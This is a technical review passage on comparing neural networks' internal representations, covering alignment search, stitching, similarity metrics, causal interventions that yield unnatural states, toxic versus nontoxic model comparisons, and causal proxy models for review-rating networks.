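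Stitching can also draw on information that the source network does not use. Suppose the source has two neurons that both hold the count, but only the second affects the network's output. A stitching map could read the count from the first neuron and pass it to the other network. A swap within the source would show that the first neuron is unused, because copying its value from one run to another wouldn't change the output. Successful stitching therefore shows that the receiving network can use something in the source's activations, but not that the two networks do the task in the same way.

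MAS also needs fewer maps than stitching. Comparing ten networks in both directions takes only ten rotations with MAS, but 90 one-way maps with stitching. However, Grant tested only pairs of networks and acknowledges that fitting more at once could make the alignments worse.

### Why a GRU's count doesn't work in a transformer

Swapping hidden states between GRUs and transformers gave low IIA, even though the states were similar by RSA and CKA. The two kinds of network track the count differently.

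A GRU's hidden vector is its only memory of the sequence, so if we overwrite a count of 3 with a count of 5, the GRU should produce five responses. A transformer can attend to every earlier token, and earlier work by Grant and others found that transformers on this task recompute the count from those tokens at each step. Overwriting the count at one token might affect the next prediction, but the transformer then recomputes the count from the original three items and stops after three responses. Grant scores a trial as correct only if the network gets every predictable token right, so this swap fails.

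Both networks' hidden states vary with the count, which could explain the high RSA and CKA scores, but these scores don't measure whether later steps depend on the stored value. The low IIA means that a finding about where the GRU stores the count does not tell us where to edit the transformer, though the transformer may still have the count.

When Grant also swapped the tokens' embeddings at every step up to a chosen point, transfer between the GRU and the transformer worked. But swapping all these embeddings is close to giving the network a different input, so the success is weak evidence about how either network counts.

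RSA also made the opposite error with the embeddings, giving them a low score even for two GRUs between which the swaps worked well. This was partly because it used a rank correlation, since an ordinary correlation raised the score almost to its maximum.

Larger models can also have similar hidden states without transferred states affecting their output. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three pairs of decoder-only language models. Hidden states were detectably similar in all three pairs, and a map between the models identified matching states far more often than chance. However, transferred states affected the generated text in only one pair. Transfers involving Mistral-7B had no measurable effect on generation, although its matching accuracies were among the highest. Three pairs are too few to show how common this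 mismatch is.

### Different kinds of number

Because MAS can swap a single variable, it can compare networks whose outputs differ. Grant trained other GRUs to respond with the number of items modulo 4, or with the number rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Each GRU fitted a program with one number variable. But swaps between GRUs trained on different tasks worked less well than aligning each GRU with its own program, so the networks seem to represent number differently.

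In another test, a GRU had to carry out up to ten additions and subtractions and report the running total after each. It needs the total so far and the number of operations left. If we replace the number of operations left with a 2 copied from the counting GRU, the arithmetic GRU should do two more operations and stop.

The count matched the number of operations left better than it matched the running total. Part of the difference came from the ranges, since totals go up to 20 but there are never more than ten operations. When Grant used only totals from 1 to 10, the match with the total improved but was still worse than the match with the operations left. This fits with the GRUs using one kind of representation for counting and another for arithmetic. An analysis of how a network counts might therefore apply to the number of operations left in the arithmetic GRU but not to the running total.

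### Toxic and nontoxic language models

Grant also tried MAS on language models, aiming eventually to diagnose a suspect model by comparing its internals with those of known good and bad ones. For the opaque models, Grant fine-tuned three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on toxic text and three on nontoxic text. Each copy then continued a set of prompts.

For each swap, Grant replaced one model's hidden states, from the first token up to a random point, with translated states from another model. The score was how often the receiving model then predicted the tokens the other model had written. Toxic models scored higher with one another than with nontoxic models. Nontoxic models' scores did not differ significantly between toxic and nontoxic partners.

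This asymmetry limits the method's use for diagnosis, because comparing a new model with known nontoxic models would reveal little about it. The score may also depend on the text itself. After the swap, the receiving model reads tokens generated by the source model, so its next predictions don't depend only on the swapped states. If toxic models write more repetitive text, they could predict one another's text well even if their internals are quite different.

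The "toxic" training data was also broad, including insults, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and any response that people had liked less than an alternative. All six models came from the same original, which should make them easier to align than independently trained ones. Each model's outputs showed how it had been trained, so the experiment did not test whether MAS could detect a tendency that is not visible in a model's outputs.

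### Recorded states in place of edits

All of these swaps required editing both networks. If one network is read-only, researchers can still record a value from it and copy that value into the other network, but they can't copy values into the read-only one. Training then includes no swap that would show which of the read-only network's directions affect its output. Grant found that the resulting rotations worked poorly for edits to that network.

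The counterfactual latent loss fills the gap with recordings. Suppose the read-only network has counted to 3 and we want to copy in a count of 8 from the other network. If the edit worked, the read-only network would be in a state that represents 8. We can't make the edit, but we can look through the recordings for a moment when that network really had counted to 8. The hidden vector from that moment, $h_{\text{CL}}$, becomes the target for the swapped vector $h'$:

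$$\mathcal X=\tfrac12\lVert h'-h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\,\frac{h'\cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert h'\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{CL}}\rVert}.$$

The first term penalises the distance between the vectors, and the second rewards them for pointing in the same direction. Training combines this loss with the swaps that are still possible.

Grant tested the method on two GRUs trained to count, treating one as read-only during training. The method matched ordinary MAS for edits to the accessible GRU. For edits to the read-only GRU, it did better than ordinary stitching and a map fitted only to the recorded vectors. Ordinary MAS, which had trained on all the swaps, provided an upper limit.

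Grant could measure the second result only because the inaccessibility was simulated, so the supposedly read-only GRU could be edited after training and its responses counted. Nobody could make this check on a real read-only network. Grant also used the check to choose which scores to report, taking them from the training step that worked best in the inaccessible direction, and reported the best of several loss weights and numbers of shared coordinates. Researchers without access would have to make these choices some other way, and might do worse.

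Recordings can replace edits in a GRU because its future behavior depends only on its current hidden vector and the inputs still to come. If a swap produced exactly a vector from the recordings, we would already know what the GRU does next. But the two vectors may differ slightly, and an error along a sensitive direction can change the output. This argument doesn't hold for a transformer, because later steps also use information from earlier tokens. A swapped vector could match a recorded one exactly at one token and still not have the expected effect.

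Recorded states are also imperfect targets. If the swapped vector is (7, 8), with the count second, and the recorded one is (6, 8), the loss penalises the difference in the unrelated first value even though the count is right. The method also needs recordings of every state the program requires. Recordings from a brain are usually partial, which is the problem that led to the false line attractors.

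As a compromise for neuroscience, Grant suggests that researchers could record activity, fit the alignment without stimulation, and then stimulate the neurons to test it. This would reduce stimulation, but the conclusion would still depend on that test, which not every laboratory can do.

### Edits that produce unnatural states

Editing a network can also give unreliable answers, because an edit can put the network in a state that no input would produce, as with the dormant pathway in the three-neuron example. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often this happens and when it matters.

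Combining parts of natural hidden vectors can easily produce an unnatural one by accident. Suppose a network's natural hidden vectors fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes in which such combinations always stay inside are boxes lined up with the axes. They also measured three common kinds of edit in language models, including the learned-rotation swaps used for the price check. In each case, the edited states were further from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other.

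An unnatural state can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the hidden vector $h$ by a matrix $W$, and $Wv=0$, then adding $v$ to $h$ doesn't change the result, because $W(h+v)=Wh$. Similarly, if later layers respond only to the sign of a value, replacing 5 with 2 might create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. Adding $v$ could still affect a claim about how much individual neurons contribute to the layer's total output, even though the total is unchanged.

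Other edits are misleading. Grant and colleagues give an example with four hidden values, $h_1$ to $h_4$, that feed three neurons:

$$\begin{aligned}n_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5),\\ n_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-0.5),\\ n_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).\end{aligned}$$

The network assigns an input to class A if the three neurons' sum is positive, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. An experimenter turns B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

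| State | Hidden values | Neurons | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first state | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, second state | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, first state | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second state | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first state, after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second state, after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

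The edit works both times, but for the first state of B it works only through the third neuron, which is never active in a natural state. The experimenter might therefore wrongly conclude from the two successes that the edit reproduces how the network recognises A.

The same edit can have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. With natural states, the network chooses C only when the context value exceeds 1.25. After the edit to the first state of B, it chooses C whenever the value exceeds 0.75. An experimenter who tested the edit only with low context values would miss this. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers vary the context and report how unnatural their edited states are.

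They also try to reduce the problem with the counterfactual latent loss, this time in networks they can edit. When they added the loss with a small weight to the search for the price-check variables, edited states moved closer to natural ones and IIA did not drop. The original data contained few matching natural states, so they had to generate extra prompts to get one for every swap. Researchers with a fixed set of recordings couldn't do this.

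In a second test, they built an artificial hidden layer with ten classes, two meaningful directions and 16 directions of noise. They changed the loss to compare only the directions that carry a variable, which removes the penalty for unrelated differences. Along the meaningful directions, the distance between edited and natural states was 0.032 when they trained the alignment on behaviour and 0.007 when they trained it on the new loss. IIA on classes left out of training was above 0.99 in both cases.

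The advantage became clearer when they trained an alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another with different spacing. The new loss gave higher IIA on the new classes. Among 30 training runs, those with more unnatural states tended to have lower IIA on these classes, and the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA.

The loss makes edited states more natural on average, but Grant and colleagues stress that it doesn't rule out hidden pathways. It also penalises both harmless and harmful differences. Researchers could still measure how far a planned edit to a read-only network would land from the recorded states, but they would have to run the network from the edited state to learn whether that distance matters.

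### Predicting outputs without seeing inside

Some networks return only outputs. Researchers can then change the input, see how the output changes, and train a known model to predict those changes. Wu and colleagues call such a model a causal proxy in their 2022 paper on restaurant reviews. Researchers know only where the proxy represents a few concepts, and they know this because training puts the concepts there.

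The reviews come from the CEBaB dataset. People rewrote 2,299 real reviews to change the opinion of the food, service, noise or ambiance while keeping the rest the same. The dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals. The opaque models were four networks that predict a rating from one to five stars.

A proxy first learns to copy the opaque model's outputs on ordinary reviews. It then has to predict the opaque model's output on a rewritten review without seeing the new text. Wu and colleagues tried two designs:

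- The input-based proxy reads the original review and an extra token that names the change, such as "service becomes negative".
- The hidden-state proxy reserves a group of neurons for each concept. To make the service negative, it reads the original review but takes the service neurons' values from a run on another review with bad service.

For the hidden-state proxy $P$ and the opaque model $N$, the second training term is

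$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{CE}\big(N(\tilde x),\ P_{H\leftarrow H(s)}(x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the original review, $\tilde x$ the rewritten one, $s$ the review that supplies the new value, and $H$ the group of neurons for the concept. This is interchange intervention training, but all the swaps take place in the proxy. The opaque model only reads text.

Wu and colleagues score a proxy by comparing its predicted change in the five output scores with the real change. Suppose a rewrite changes the opaque model's scores by (0.1, 0.5, 0.1, −0.5, −0.2), and the proxy predicts (0, 0.3, 0.3, −0.4, −0.2). The error is the length of the difference between these vectors, about 0.32. The table gives average errors on test reviews, where lower is better. The last two columns cover methods trained on human rewrites.

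| Opaque model | Best earlier method | Concept predictor | Hidden-state proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The concept predictor estimates the opinion on each of the four concepts and computes the rating from those estimates. It gained almost nothing from the rewrites, so the proxies' advantage probably comes from how they used the extra data.

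Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to rewrite each review and ran the opaque model on the result. The error was 0.43 for GPT-2 and 0.49 for the LSTM, which was better than the hidden-state proxy on the LSTM. When the examples were existing reviews that happened to differ in one concept, which are easier to collect, the proxy did better than GPT-3 on the LSTM, with an error of 0.64 compared with 0.76. Much stronger language models have appeared since 2022 and would probably produce better rewrites, which would weaken the case for training a proxy just to predict outputs.

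The study also used more than the opaque model's outputs, because every proxy started as a copy of that model, with the same architecture and weights. An outsider who could only submit reviews would have to start from a different network, and these error scores don't measure how well that would work.

### Same predictions, different mechanisms

Despite that head start, the proxies did not end up working just like the opaque models. Wu and colleagues found that each hidden-state proxy predicted its own response to a rewrite more accurately than it predicted the opaque model's response. The error was 0.36 rather than 0.41 for the GPT-2 proxy, and 0.42 rather than 0.54 for the LSTM proxy.

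An example review that complains about loud music and praises the friendly waiters supports the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues traced how each word affected the rating through the neurons reserved for each concept. In the proxy, "loud" had the strongest negative effect through the noise neurons, and "friendly" and "waiter" had strong positive effects through the service neurons. The same neurons in the original opaque model showed no such division. The proxy's training created the division, so finding it in the proxy is no evidence that the opaque model has it too.

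Even a proxy with no error would not establish which mechanism the opaque network uses. Suppose two models rate reviews in which food and service each count as 1 for good and −1 for bad. The first stores the two opinions separately and outputs 3 + food + service. The second stores only their sum and adds 3. Both give the same rating to every review and every rewrite, so a single proxy with separate neurons for service predicts both perfectly, even though the second model does not store service separately.

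Suppose a base review has good food and bad service, and a source review has bad food and good service. Both get three stars. Copying the service value from the source to the base raises the rating to five in both the proxy and the first model. The second model has only the sum to copy, which is 0 for both reviews, so its rating stays at three.

Recording the models' stored values could reveal this difference, which no rewritten review could. The second model stores the same value for both reviews, so nobody could decode the service opinion from it, whereas anyone could read that opinion directly from the first model.
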